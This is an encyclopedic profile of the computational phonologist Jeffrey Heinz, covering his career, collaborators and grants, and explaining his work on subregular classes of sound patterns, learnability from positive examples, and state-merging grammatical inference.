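# Jeffrey Heinz: computational phonologist and learnability theorist

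## Who is Jeffrey Heinz, and what question runs through his career?

Jeffrey Heinz is a linguist at Stony Brook University in New York who uses mathematics to study phonology, the sound patterns of languages. Throughout his career, he has asked why human languages have the sound patterns they do, out of all the patterns one could invent, and how people learn those patterns from examples. These are two parts of the same question. If the sound patterns of every language fall within a narrow mathematical family, a learner who considers only that family has much less to work out, and the learner's limits may explain why patterns outside the family don't occur.

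On his home page, *Jeffrey Heinz*, Heinz describes his work in technical terms. He characterises subclasses of the regular languages (roughly, patterns that a very simple machine can check), designs algorithms that learn them, and asks what they mean for patterns in language and elsewhere. This field is usually called computational phonology, a loose label. As Daland (2014) pointed out in *What is computational phonology?*, people use it for formal language theory, computer models of mental processes, and methods that draw on large collections of text. Heinz works mainly in formal language theory, where a result is normally a theorem with a proof, but he has also built databases, run simulations and done fieldwork.

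### Career

Heinz's curriculum vitae (2022) lists two bachelor's degrees from the University of Maryland, College Park, both from 1996, one in mathematics and one in linguistics. From 1997 to 1999 he taught mathematics as a Peace Corps volunteer at Choiseul Bay Secondary School in the Solomon Islands, and later taught English in Japan for a year. He arrived at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2001 as a student affairs officer for the music departments. By 2002 he was working with a native speaker of Kwara'ae, an Austronesian language of the Solomon Islands.

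Heinz's first research topic was metathesis, the swapping of neighbouring sounds, in the language Kwara'ae. There, a consonant followed by a vowel comes out as the vowel followed by the consonant. He wrote his master's thesis on it and spent part of the summer of 2005 doing fieldwork in Arabala, on the island of Malaita. In 2012, he and two Delaware students, Jane Chandlee and Angeliki Athanasopoulou, published evidence that metathesis patterns belong to a restricted class of functions that a simple machine can compute in one pass through the word.

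Heinz received his doctorate from UCLA in 2007. His dissertation, *Inductive Learning of Phonotactic Patterns*, examined how a learner could infer a language's restrictions on sound combinations from a sample of its words. Edward Stabler, a mathematical linguist, and Kie Zuraw, a phonologist, co-chaired the committee, and the work combines their two fields.

The University of Delaware hired him that year as an assistant professor of linguistics and cognitive science, then promoted him to associate professor in 2012 and professor in 2016. He also held a joint appointment in computer and information sciences, which began in 2009 according to Heinz and in 2010 according to Stony Brook University's faculty biography, *Jeffrey Heinz*.

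At Delaware, Heinz led one half of a project on word stress, the extra prominence that a speaker gives to one syllable over its neighbours. Some languages fix the position of stress. Hungarian stresses the first syllable of a word, and Polish usually stresses the second-to-last. Other languages have rules that depend on how heavy each syllable is, and these quickly get complicated. Heinz and Harry van der Hulst of the University of Connecticut won about $415,000 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to build StressTyp2, a database of the stress patterns of the world's languages, between 2011 and 2015. The database matters to his larger question because anyone who claims that all real patterns fall inside some mathematical class needs a list of real patterns to check the claim against. Heinz and van der Hulst also edited two volumes on stress with Rob Goedemans, which Cambridge University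 Press published in 2016 and 2019.

Heinz moved to Stony Brook in 2017 as a professor jointly appointed in the Department of Linguistics and the Institute for Advanced Computational Science, and he has directed the university's computational linguistics laboratory since. He still held the joint appointment in February 2026, when Stony Brook University's *How Much Does AI Really Understand* (2026) profiled him and his benchmark of 1,800 artificial languages for testing neural networks. In it, he argued that it should be possible to design systems that "generalize accurately and quickly from small amounts of data". Human learners already do this, and he has been interested in this kind of learning since his dissertation.

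The Linguistic Society of America gave him its Early Career Award in 2017 because, as quoted by Stony Brook University, his contributions had led to "a new computational science of inference and learning as applied to language". In 2022 the State University of New York, of which Stony Brook is part, gave him its Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Scholarship and Creative Activities.

The largest grant on Heinz's record, an NSF traineeship of about $3 million that began in 2021, has little to do with phonology. Its subject is bias in data, people and institutions. The psychologist Susan Brennan leads it, and Heinz is one of four co-leaders. According to Stony Brook University's *About Us*, the programme puts doctoral students from computer science and statistics into joint research courses with students from fields such as linguistics, psychology and economics. The computer science and statistics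 students learn where data come from, while the others learn how to handle them. According to Stony Brook University's *News*, Brennan told a 2026 meeting that the project was close to its no-cost extension (extra time without extra money) and that its training model would continue in a new Department of Technology, AI, and Society.

Heinz has published fewer books than journal articles, of which he had 26 by late 2022. Besides the two volumes on stress, there is a 2015 textbook, *Grammatical Inference for Computational Linguistics*, written with Colin de la Higuera and Menno van Zaanen, and a 2016 collection on the same subject. In October 2022 he also had a contract with Oxford University Press for *Doing Computational Phonology*, a volume of about 300 pages in which colleagues and students would explain why and how to do this kind of work. It does not seem to have come out yet, since his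 home page still lists three edited books, the same number as in 2022.

### Students and colleagues

Heinz co-wrote much of the work people cite as his, often with his doctoral students. By late 2022 he had supervised eight dissertations alone and four with a colleague.

Regine Lai, who finished at Delaware in 2012, was the first. She studied whether the learning of sound patterns has restrictions of its own, and she and Heinz worked on vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word have to agree in some respect. Jane Chandlee followed in 2014. She extended the theory from restrictions on words to processes, which turn the form of a word in a speaker's memory into the form the speaker pronounces. Adam Jardine (2016) worked with Heinz on learning long-distance restrictions and on the diagrams in which phonologists put tones and vowels on separate lines.

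The other three took their doctorates at Stony Brook. Hossep Dolatian (2020), whom Heinz supervised with Christina Bethin, studied reduplication, the copying of all or part of a word, as in Indonesian *buku* "book" and *buku-buku* "books". Copying is difficult for the simplest machines, which read a word once and cannot go back, so Dolatian and Heinz modelled it with machines that can move in both directions. Jonathan Rawski (2021) wrote with Heinz on learning theory and its implications for neural networks. Dakotah Lambert (2022) works on the algebra that underlies the classes of patterns. According to Stony Brook University's *Ph.D. Recipients*, Rawski is at San José State University and Dolatian is at the software company ServiceNow. Lambert has since become an assistant professor of computer science, according to Lake Forest College's *Dakotah Lambert*.

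Lambert came to Heinz through James Rogers, a computer scientist at Earlham College in Indiana, where Lambert earned his first degree. From 2010, Rogers and Heinz worked out much of the mathematics of the simpler classes together, often with undergraduate co-authors. Lambert co-authored one of those papers in 2013.

William Idsardi, a phonologist at the University of Maryland, has worked with Heinz to explain the programme to other people. They published a short piece in *Science* in 2011 on the difference in complexity between sentences and words, and edited a special issue of *Phonology* in 2017. The University of Maryland's *Bill and Jeff Heinz on computational phonology* (2017) sorts the issue's nine papers into statistical comparison of models, simulation, and theorems about what phonological patterns are.

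Herbert Tanner, a robotics engineer at Delaware, was an unusual collaborator for Heinz. He was interested in robots that learn about their surroundings, and he led two projects, together worth about $2.2 million, on which Heinz was a co-investigator. Tanner also contributed to Heinz's work on phonology. Heinz wrote the 2011 paper that introduced one of the main classes in his theory with Tanner and Chetan Rawal, a mechanical engineering student.

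Heinz, Chandlee (now at Haverford College) and Jardine (now at Rutgers University) still work together. They have held linked NSF grants since September 2024, and the Stony Brook grant runs to August 2027. Stony Brook's *Collaborative Research* lists its share as $195,040, and Rutgers's *Adam Jardine Awarded Collaborative Research Grant* lists Jardine's as $182,694. The English words "atomize" and "atomic" illustrate the problem they are studying. Speakers recognise the root "atom" in both words, even though its vowels sound different in each. Many linguists think that speakers store one abstract form of the root and use rules to derive both pronunciations from it. But nobody hears the abstract form, so a child has to work out the stored forms and the rules at the same time, using each to infer the other.

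Earlier models made this easier by giving the learner a set of constraints in advance to rank or weight. *Computational Locality and Morpho-phonological Learning* (Chandlee, 2026), written for a talk in April 2026, announced a model that relies instead on strict locality, the property of depending only on short stretches of neighbouring sounds.

### Patterns as sets of strings

The programme is easiest to see in phonotactics, a language's restrictions on which sequences of sounds can form words. English speakers agree that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. Neither is in the dictionary, so speakers can't be consulting a memorised list of words. They have learned something general from particular words.

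To study that knowledge mathematically, Heinz and his colleagues treat a pattern as a set. Let Σ be a finite alphabet of symbols, here the sounds of English, and let Σ* be the set of all finite strings over that alphabet. A formal language is any subset L of Σ*. The constraint "No word begins with *bn*" defines one such subset, which contains "blick" but not "bnick". It also contains many strings that could not be English words, because it bans only those that begin with *bn*. The full phonotactics of English would be the intersection of many sets like this one.

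A finite-state automaton is a machine that decides whether a string belongs to such a set. It has a fixed number of states, reads the string one symbol at a time, and moves to a new state depending only on its present state and the symbol it has just read. For the ban on initial *bn*, four states are enough:

- In state 1 the machine has read nothing. A *b* takes it to state 2, any other sound to state 3.
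- In state 2 it has read an initial *b*. An *n* takes it to state 4, any other sound to state 3.
- In state 3 the word is safe, and the machine stays there whatever comes next.
- In state 4 the word has broken the rule, and the machine stays there too.

The machine accepts a string if it ends in any state except 4. "Blick" takes it through states 1 and 2 to state 3, where it stays. "Bnick" sends it to state 4 at the second sound.

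A regular language is a formal language that some finite-state automaton recognises. The set of strings with some number of *a*'s followed by exactly as many *b*'s is the standard example of a language that is not regular. Recognising it requires keeping count of the *a*'s, and a finite number of states cannot store a count that has no upper limit. Sentences seem to need this kind of memory, since each noun in "the cat the dog chased fled" must be matched with a later verb and such nesting can in principle continue indefinitely, but sound patterns apparently do not. Heinz (2011), in *Computational Phonology*, argued that all phonological patterns are regular and proposed the stronger hypothesis that they are all subregular.

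A subregular class contains some but not all of the regular languages. One example is the class of strictly local languages, in which a string is allowed if every run of adjacent symbols of a fixed short length is allowed. If the edge of a word counts as a symbol, the ban on initial *bn* is strictly local with a window of three symbols, because it forbids only the run of edge, *b*, *n*.

By contrast, a rule that every word must contain an even number of *b*'s defines a language that is regular but not strictly local for any window. It is regular because a machine with two states can enforce the rule by switching states at each *b*. To see why it is not strictly local, suppose the window is *k* symbols wide. The rule allows a word with two *b*'s and *k* *a*'s before, between and after them, so every run of *k* symbols in that word must be good. A word with one *b* and *k* *a*'s on either side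 contains exactly the same runs, so it would also have to be good, even though it has an odd number of *b*'s. Phonologists know of no language with a rule like this, though it is among the easiest for a machine to enforce. The subregular hypothesis is an attempt to explain why such rules are missing.

### Learning from examples

Suppose a child has heard only "black", "bleed" and "blue". These words fit several hypotheses: the language has just three words, every word begins with *bl*, no word begins with *bn*, or any string of sounds can be a word. Because the data fit all of these, which one the child adopts depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Every learner that goes beyond its data has some bias, but one that can guess only strictly local languages has a stronger bias than one that can guess any regular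 language.

Judging whether a given bias is good enough requires a definition of success. Heinz most often starts from the one E. Mark Gold gave in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In Gold's definition, a learner receives an endless sequence of strings from some language L. The sequence includes every string in L, possibly with repetitions, and no strings from outside L. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. It identifies L in the limit if, for every such sequence, it eventually settles on a correct grammar for L and never changes its guess again. A class of languages is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every language in the class.

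The definition sets no limit on how long the learner takes and does not require it to recognize when it has finished. But the learner must succeed on data presented in any order, including one an adversary has chosen to mislead it.

A learner can easily identify any language in the class of all finite languages by guessing the set of strings it has seen so far. Eventually it has seen every string in the language, and the guess stops changing. But Gold proved that no learner can identify, from positive examples alone, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

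To prove this, suppose that some learner identifies the whole class, and let the strings of the infinite language be *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on. We show the learner *w*₁ repeatedly. This is a legitimate presentation of the finite language {*w*₁}, so the learner must eventually guess {*w*₁}. Once it does, we show it *w*₂ repeatedly. The sequence so far is now the start of a legitimate presentation of {*w*₁, *w*₂}, so the learner must eventually guess that language. We then continue in the same way with *w*₃ and every later string. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, so the full sequence is a legitimate presentation of that language. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies every language in the class.

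A learner who guesses cautiously can thus be made to revise its guess forever, and one who guesses the infinite language can never find out from positive examples that its guess is too large. Gold also showed that a learner who is told which strings are not in the language can identify far larger classes, including all the regular languages. But children mostly hear what people do say, and parents rarely tell them that a form like "bnick" isn't a word.

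The regular languages include every finite language and infinitely many infinite ones, so Gold's theorem applies to them as a class. Even if all sound patterns are regular, then, that fact alone can't explain how anyone learns them from examples. A smaller class may avoid this problem if it excludes some finite languages, as the class of strictly local languages with a window of two symbols does. It excludes the language whose only word is *aa*, because a grammar that lets a word start with *a*, end with *a* and have one *a* follow another must also accept *a*, *aaa* and every longer string of *a*'s. Gold's proof doesn't apply to such a class, but someone still has to find an algorithm that learns it and prove that the algorithm works.

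## Which sound patterns are learnable, and how did he show it?

In his dissertation, *Inductive Learning of Phonotactic Patterns*, Heinz argued that real phonotactic patterns fall into small subsets of the logically possible ones, and that a learner can use the properties defining those subsets to generalise from limited experience. He gave learning algorithms, with proofs, for restrictions on adjacent sounds and for agreement between sounds that may be far apart. He also gave an algorithm for stress that works on most of the known patterns.

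Tying the learner to the patterns like this was unusual. In Optimality Theory, all languages share one set of constraints and differ only in how they rank them. The standard learning algorithms look for a ranking whatever the constraints are. Heinz (2009) pointed out in *On the role of locality in learning stress patterns* that these algorithms would stay the same even if the constraints predicted a quite different range of languages. He wanted the learner's way of generalising to determine which patterns can exist.

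### Adjacent sounds

To learn patterns in adjacent sounds, the learner only needs to list every run of *k* symbols in its input words, counting each word edge as a symbol. It accepts a new word if every run of *k* symbols in that word is on the list. For example, if *k* is 3 and the input has words of the shapes CVCV and CVCCV, where C is a consonant and V is a vowel, the learner will accept the new shape CVCCVCV because each run of three in it occurs in one of the other two. It will reject any word with three consonants in a row.

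This learner identifies the strictly local languages with window *k* in the limit. A finite alphabet has only finitely many runs of length *k*. Every run that occurs in the language eventually appears in the data, and no other run does, so the list stops growing after finitely many additions and is correct from then on.

The number of possible runs grows quickly as the window widens. With 40 sounds, there are 64,000 possible runs of three and over 100 million runs of five, and some restrictions span more than five sounds.

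### Agreement at a distance

Navajo does not allow a word to mix two groups of sibilants, or hissing sounds: those like *s* and those like *ʃ*, the sound English spells *sh*. In *Learning Long-Distance Agreement Phonotactics*, Heinz (2007) cited *dasdo:lis*, "he has his foot raised", whose sibilants are both of the *s* type. The restriction is long-distance, so the invented form *dasdo:liʃ* breaks it even though four sounds separate the sibilants.

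Such patterns had looked hard to learn because, as Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes observed in 2003, the number of environments a learner might have to consider rises exponentially with word length. Heinz's precedence learner ignores distance. For each word in the data, it records every pair (*a*, *b*) such that *a* occurs somewhere before *b*. It then accepts a word only if it has recorded all of that word's pairs.

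Suppose the learner hears two invented words, "sotos" and "ʃotoʃ".

- From "sotos" it records (s, o), (s, t), (s, s), (o, t), (o, o), (o, s), (t, o) and (t, s).
- From "ʃotoʃ" it adds (ʃ, o), (ʃ, t), (ʃ, ʃ), (o, ʃ) and (t, ʃ).
- It accepts the unseen word "sootoos", because all of that word's pairs are on the list.
- It rejects "sotoʃ", because *s* has never come before *ʃ*.

A learner that records only adjacent pairs gets both new words wrong. It accepts "sotoʃ" because the data contain *so*, *ot*, *to* and *oʃ*, as well as words that start with *s* and words that end with *ʃ*. It rejects "sootoos" because no word in the data has two *o*'s side by side.

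The precedence learner also rejects words containing pairs it hasn't encountered. It would reject any word with two *t*'s until its input included one, such as "stot". But four sounds make only 16 pairs, and 40 sounds make 1,600, so its list of pairs must eventually stop growing, as the list of adjacent runs does.

Heinz published the learner in *Learning long-distance phonotactics* (2010). It cannot count the sounds between two others, so it cannot learn, for instance, that two sibilants must agree only when exactly two sounds separate them. Heinz argued that this explains why long-distance restrictions do not depend on such counts. Some real patterns do depend on distance, however. In Ndonga, a Bantu language, nasal consonants agree only if they are in adjacent syllables, and in 2007 Heinz left that case for later. The learner can also acquire rules that have no phonetic motivation, such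 as a ban on *b* anywhere before *ʒ*, unless extra restrictions exclude them.

The languages it identifies are the strictly piecewise languages with a window of two. A string *v* is a subsequence of *w* if deleting zero or more symbols from *w* leaves *v*. A strictly piecewise grammar lists the allowed subsequences up to some length *k*, the window, and its language contains exactly the words whose subsequences up to that length are all on the list. Heinz and Rogers, in *Estimating Strictly Piecewise Distributions*, gave an equivalent description: whenever the language contains a word, it also contains every subsequence of that word.

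### Blocking sounds and tiers

This property makes blocking a problem. The 2010 paper presented the absence of blocking from long-distance agreement as a success of the learner, but related patterns do have blocking. The Latin suffix *-alis*, as in *navalis* "naval", usually becomes *-aris* after a stem with an *l*, as in *solaris* "solar". This avoids a second *l*. But if an *r* stands between the two *l*'s, the suffix keeps its *l*, as in *floralis* "floral". The rule has exceptions, including *legalis* "legal".

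No strictly piecewise grammar can express this rule. If it accepts *floralis*, it must also accept *floalis*, the same string with the *r* deleted, even though no *r* then separates the two *l*'s. Strictly local grammars can't express the rule either, because the two *l*'s can be farther apart than any fixed window.

Phonologists have long described such cases with a tier, a separate line that holds only some of the sounds. Heinz, Rawal and Tanner turned the idea into a class of formal languages in 2011. A tier-based strictly local grammar specifies a set of sounds, erases all the others, and applies a strictly local grammar to what is left. For Latin, the tier contains *l* and *r*, and the grammar forbids two adjacent *l*'s on it. *Floralis* leaves *lrl*, which is allowed, but *solalis* would leave *ll*. Navajo works the same way with a tier of sibilants. A tier that contains every sound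 gives the ordinary strictly local languages.

If the learner knows the tier, it can erase the other sounds and keep a list as before. But a child has to discover the tier, and a language with 40 sounds has about a trillion possible tiers. Jardine and Heinz showed in 2016 that the learner does not have to search them all when the window is two sounds long. Their algorithm starts with every sound on the tier and removes a sound when the data show that it is not restricted and does not block a restriction. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the amount of data.

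### Noisy data and graded judgements

These learners treat every word they receive as grammatical. A single loanword or slip of the tongue with *s* before *ʃ* would permanently add that pair to the precedence learner's list of allowed pairs, and the learner would miss the harmony. In 2007 Heinz replied that how people handle exceptions is an empirical question, and that learning with a small margin of error is provably possible under some kinds of noise. In Navajo texts, exceptions do largely hide the harmony at the level of whole words, so a child may first have to divide words into their parts.

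The learners also answer only yes or no, while speakers give graded judgements. English speakers tend to find "bwick" worse than "blick" but better than "bnick". Hayes and Wilson (2008), in *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning*, built a learner for this kind of knowledge. Both had served on Heinz's dissertation committee. Their grammar gives each constraint *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. If a word *x* violates that constraint *C*ᵢ(*x*) times, its total penalty is

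*h*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*C*ᵢ(*x*),

and the grammar gives it a probability proportional to *e*^(−*h*(*x*)). The learner constructs the constraints itself and sets the weights to fit the data, so one odd word can lower a weight without wiping out a constraint. The grammars it learned accurately predicted the results of an experiment on speakers' judgements.

Hayes and Wilson's basic model could not learn vowel harmony or stress. They had to add tiers for harmony and metrical grids (diagrams of relative prominence) for stress, and they took this as evidence for both representations. The precedence learner needs no tier for simple harmony because it tracks the order of sounds, not their adjacency.

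Linguists who add probabilities to a grammar must still decide what information it can use. Heinz noted in his 2011 survey that a regular language remains regular when its grammar assigns numbers instead of yes or no, because its complexity depends on the structure of the grammar. He and Rogers had already built a probabilistic version of the strictly piecewise grammar. The probability of the next sound depends on which sounds occurred earlier in the word, however far back, and each earlier sound contributes independently. They showed how to estimate these probabilities efficiently from positive examples, and expected people to use the model alongside ones based on adjacent sounds.

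Graded judgements may not require a graded grammar, because a rating can also reflect how many similar words a speaker knows or how hard the word is to hear. Kalina Kostyszyn and Heinz argued in 2022 for a categorical account of Polish speakers' graded judgements of consonant clusters at the start of words. Gradience is therefore a weak objection to the subregular classes, but a stronger one to the list-keeping learners, which cannot predict ratings without an added theory of where ratings come from.

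### Stress and neighbourhoods

Some languages stress the leftmost heavy syllable of a word or, if the word has none, its last syllable. Neither adjacent runs nor precedence pairs can capture the full range of such stress rules, so Heinz looked for a more general kind of locality in the finite-state automata that recognise stress patterns. These automata use syllables as their symbols.

He defined the 1-1 neighbourhood of a state as the set of symbols on the arrows into it and the set of symbols on the arrows out of it, together with whether the machine can start or stop there. A machine is 1-1 neighbourhood-distinct if no two of its states have the same neighbourhood, and a pattern is 1-1 neighbourhood-distinct if at least one such machine recognises it. Larger neighbourhoods include longer paths into and out of the state.

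If a language stresses the first syllable and every third one after it, its machine passes through three states between stresses. It enters the first on a stressed syllable, enters and leaves the second on unstressed syllables, and leaves the third on a stressed syllable, so all three have different neighbourhoods. If stress falls on every fourth syllable instead, the machine needs two states in the middle. It enters and leaves both on unstressed syllables, so their neighbourhoods are identical. Stress on every second or third syllable occurs in real languages, but the one reported case of stress on every fourth, in Hungarian, is controversial.

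Heinz tested the idea on 422 languages from more than 70 families, with 109 distinct stress patterns. In his dissertation, he found that 414 of the 422 languages had 1-1 neighbourhood-distinct patterns. In his 2009 paper, he counted patterns instead and found that 107 of the 109 were neighbourhood-distinct in this way. The two exceptions are an account of Hindi that other linguists dispute and the pattern of Içuã Tupi, a Brazilian language with only two families of speakers left when a linguist described it in 1968. In Içuã Tupi, stress falls on the second-to-last syllable in words of up to four syllables and on the third-to-last in longer words. Heinz saw little choice but to accept this description.

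His learner first builds a machine that accepts only the words it is given, with one state for each different beginning of a word. It then merges states that have the same neighbourhood. Suppose it is given words of one to four syllables, all with stress on the first. The machine is a chain of five states, and the third and fourth have the same neighbourhood, because an unstressed syllable leads into and out of each. When the learner merges them, the arrow between them becomes a loop, and the machine now accepts words of any length with stress on the first syllable.

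This version learned 85 of the 109 patterns. A version that builds its machine from the ends of words learned 96. Both make mistakes only by accepting words they should reject, so Heinz combined them into a learner that accepts a word only when both versions accept it. The combined learner learned 100 patterns, covering 413 of the 422 languages, including one pattern that neither version learned alone. It fails on the unattested every-fourth-syllable pattern because it merges the two middle states and can no longer distinguish "exactly three" unstressed syllables from "at least two".

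The nine failures include patterns from three Arabic dialects, Pirahã and both exceptions above. In each case the learner allows extra stress placements. Heinz suggested that fieldworkers may have overlooked optional or secondary stresses, which would make some of these patterns learnable. This is testable, but until someone confirms it, the failures count against his hypothesis that the learner can learn every phonotactic pattern. The test was also generous because the learner received every possible word up to a given length, while a child's vocabulary may well have gaps. With a limit of five syllables, the learner received 62 word types for a pattern with two kinds of syllable and 1,364 for one with four.

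### The subregular hypothesis

The hypothesis that all sound patterns are subregular generalises from these cases. Lambert, Rawski and Heinz (2021) argued for it on two grounds. The regular languages as a whole are not learnable under Gold's criterion or under a later one that requires only a probably approximately correct answer, and known sound patterns do not need the full power of the regular languages. They also showed that the learner can record the pieces of a word in the same way for each class, with the class determined by what counts as a piece. Adjacent symbols give the strictly local languages, symbols in order at any distance give the strictly piecewise ones, and adjacent symbols on a tier give the tier-based ones.

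"Subregular" on its own rules out rather little. The hypothesis becomes informative when someone names a particular class and looks for patterns outside it.

Copying is the hardest case for the claim that sound patterns are regular. If a language can double words of any length, the set of doubled words is not regular, because a finite-state automaton checking them would have to store a first half of unlimited length. Dolatian and Heinz's two-way machine can produce the doubled words with only a few states, but the set is still not regular. One possible reply is that copying belongs to word formation, and that a listener can tell *buku-buku* could be an Indonesian word without recognising it as a double. This reply is convincing only if there are independent reasons to treat copying as word formation rather than phonology.

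Sentences go beyond the regular languages more clearly. In *Sentence and word complexity*, a short 2011 piece in *Science*, Heinz and Idsardi asked whether people learn sentence patterns and sound patterns by different mechanisms. If people used one mechanism for both, they could presumably learn non-regular sound patterns too, and it would be odd that no language has them. Heinz told the University of Delaware that "when learning phonology, we leap in one way" and that in syntax we leap in another. The longer paper he and Idsardi wrote, *What Complexity Differences Reveal About Domains in Language* (2013), called separate mechanisms the best explanation then available.

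The difference may lie in the representations instead. Heinz and Idsardi compared strings of sounds with strings of words, but most syntacticians think that sentences have a tree structure, and patterns that are complex in strings can be simple in trees. *Subregular linguistics* argues for a unified view of phonology, word formation and syntax on this basis. If that view is right, the same kind of learner could learn sound patterns from strings and sentence patterns from trees.

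### Experiments on human learners

People may be able to learn a sound pattern even if none of the world's languages has it. Harmony may be common because speakers tend to blur nearby sounds together, and over generations the blurring becomes a rule. Regine Lai therefore tested learning directly with artificial-language experiments, in which participants hear invented words that follow a rule and then respond to new ones.

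Lai (2015), in *Learnable vs. unlearnable harmony patterns*, compared ordinary sibilant harmony with a rule, found in no known language, that requires only the first and last sibilants to agree. A word like "sotoʃos" violates ordinary harmony but satisfies the first-last rule. The first-last rule is not strictly piecewise, because deleting the final "os" from that word leaves "sotoʃ", which the rule forbids. It belongs to the locally testable languages, a larger class whose grammars can combine conditions on runs of adjacent sounds. Such a grammar can forbid words that both begin with *s* and end in *ʃ*, while allowing words that do only one of these.

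Lai found a general bias towards learning ordinary harmony, as the hypothesis predicts. Avcu and Hestvik (2020) tried to replicate her result in *Unlearnable phonotactics*. Their participants were also significantly more sensitive to violations of ordinary harmony, but they showed some sensitivity to the first-last rule as well. Avcu and Hestvik attributed this to learning mechanisms outside language, which would mean that people can partly learn a supposedly unlearnable pattern, but not as a linguistic one.

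White, Kager and colleagues (2018) suggested another possibility, that learners may give priority to the prominent edges of words. This could make a link between distant sounds easier to learn when both are near an edge, which might explain the remaining sensitivity to the first-last rule. It also makes Lai's result more surprising, since her participants found the rule about edges harder.

Avcu and Hestvik's explanation depends on the restriction being specific to language, and a little evidence supports this. A small project at Delaware from 2011 to 2013 tested comparable patterns outside language. According to the National Science Foundation (2011) award record, the restriction did not appear when people learned visual patterns, and it took a different form with non-speech sounds.

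## What is grammatical inference, and what has he used it for?

Heinz's phonotactic learners belong to grammatical inference, a field of theoretical computer science. Its algorithms take in information about a language and return a grammar for it. The information may be a list of strings from the language, a list of strings marked as in or out of the language, or answers to the algorithm's queries. The grammar is a finite description, such as an automaton, of a usually infinite set of strings.

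In grammatical inference, the aim is to prove that a single algorithm finds a correct grammar for every language in some class. Heinz, de la Higuera and van Zaanen, in *Formal and Empirical Grammatical Inference*, the slides of a 2011 tutorial, compared this to checking a random number generator. Nobody can show that the generator works by pointing to a number it has produced, but it may be possible to prove something about its method. Someone fitting a statistical model, by contrast, typically adjusts its parameters until its errors on the data are small, then tests it on held-out data. A good score is little evidence of which other patterns the model could have learned, or how much data it would have needed to learn them.

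Such a proof specifies the class, the kind of data and, ideally, limits on time and data. The limit on data often takes the form of a characteristic sample, a finite set of examples. Once the learner's data include the whole sample, its grammar is correct and stays correct. Learning is efficient in this sense if the running time and the size of the sample grow only polynomially. José Oncina and Pedro García gave an efficient algorithm for learning all the regular languages in 1992, but it also needs examples of strings outside the language.

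If a learner with such a proof returns a wrong grammar, the data must be at fault. Without a proof, the learner may have what the slides call a hidden bias, meaning that people believe it can learn a class when it can learn only part of it. But the slides acknowledge that in practice nobody knows whether the data meet the theorem's conditions.

### The textbook

Heinz gave the tutorial with Colin de la Higuera and Menno van Zaanen at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Portland, Oregon. According to *Jeffrey Heinz's Talks, Tutorials, and Posters*, de la Higuera presented formal learning theory, Heinz regular patterns, and van Zaanen non-regular ones. The middle three chapters of their textbook, *Grammatical Inference for Computational Linguistics* (2015), cover the same subjects in the same order.

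According to their biographies on AbeBooks, the three had different expertise. De la Higuera, a computer scientist at Nantes, had published a monograph on grammatical inference in 2010. Van Zaanen, at Tilburg, built systems that look for structure in real, often messy data, including text and music. Heinz contributed the phonology and the subregular classes.

The book has 139 pages and five chapters, and is for computational linguists who may not know formal language theory. The first chapter defines grammars and inference. The second covers criteria of learning and surveys types of grammar, from finite-state automata to the context-free grammars that linguists use for sentences. The third uses stress patterns in Pintupi, an Australian language, and Kwakwala, a language of British Columbia, to explain how regular languages are learned. The fourth covers sentences and substitutability, the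 idea that expressions belong to the same category if they can replace each other in the same contexts. The fifth lists open problems.

Lamont and Moe (2016) reviewed it for the LINGUIST List, a news service for linguists. Both were computational linguists with little experience of grammatical inference, so they were close to the intended readers. They called it "a strong introduction" that a determined reader could finish in a weekend, and liked how it tied each piece of theory to a task. They also thought it covered the theory quickly in places and might overwhelm readers without a background in formal languages.

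### State merging

The main technique in Heinz's chapter is state merging, which his stress learner also uses. The learner builds a tree with one state for each beginning of a word, then merges states. Merging keeps every path through the tree, so the resulting machine accepts all the original words and usually some new ones.

If the data are just "ta" and "tatata", the tree is a single line of seven states, because every beginning of the first word is also a beginning of the second. Each state's number, from 0 to 6, is how many letters the machine has read. The machine accepts in states 2 and 6, where the two words end.

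One learner merges states reached by the same letter. States 1, 3 and 5 follow a *t*, so they become one state. States 2, 4 and 6 follow an *a*, so they become another, which accepts because 2 and 6 did. The machine now goes from the start to the *t* state, then to the *a* state, and back to the *t* state if another *t* follows. It accepts "tata", "tatatata" and any other word made of repeated "ta".

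Dana Angluin's 1982 learner instead starts by merging the accepting states, 2 and 6. It then merges any two states from which the same letter leads to the same state. An *a* leads from both 1 and 5 to the new accepting state, so 1 and 5 merge. A *t* leads from both 0 and 4 to that merged state, so 0 and 4 merge too. State 3 stays as it was. The result is a loop of four states that accepts only words with an odd number of "ta"s, so it accepts five of them but rejects "tata".

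The two learners had the same data, and both of their grammars fit it. They differed only in their merging criterion, so that criterion is the inductive bias. The first learner provably identifies the strictly local languages with a window of two in the limit from positive examples, and Angluin's does the same for the reversible languages. Some reversible languages have rules that depend on whether a count is odd or even. Phonologists have not found such rules in any human language, so the first learner's bias looks more like a human one.

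The tutorial slides report, however, that merging states with the same last two syllables learns only 44 of the 109 stress patterns in Heinz's collection. Using the last five syllables raises this to 81, and the other 28 are not strictly local for a window of any length. Heinz learned 100 of the 109 patterns by merging states according to his neighbourhood criterion instead.

A learner with negative examples can merge more freely. Oncina and García's algorithm, RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), works outward from the root of the tree and tries to merge each state it reaches with one it has already settled. It makes the merge whenever the resulting automaton still agrees with all the examples, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes it. If the data had included "tata" as a non-word, RPNI could not have returned the first grammar above.

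### Rules that change sounds

Phonologists also study the processes that turn stored forms into pronounced ones. The German word *Hund* "dog" ends in a *t* sound, but its plural *Hunde* has a *d*. In the usual analysis, speakers store the root with a *d*, and a rule called final devoicing turns *d* into *t* at the end of a word. It also turns *b* into *p* and *g* into *k*. This rule is a function from strings to strings, and a transducer, which is an automaton that writes symbols as it reads, can compute it.

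State merging also works on transducers. In 1993 Oncina and colleagues published OSTIA, an algorithm that provably learns the subsequential functions, a large class that a deterministic transducer can compute in one pass. But Daniel Gildea and Daniel Jurafsky showed in 1996 that it failed to learn German final devoicing from dictionary data. This did not contradict the proof, which assumes that the data contain a characteristic sample, because a dictionary need not contain one. Gildea and Jurafsky got better results by using assumptions from phonology to guide the merging. In the 2011 tutorial, Heinz asked whether a well-defined subclass of the subsequential functions might be the better solution.

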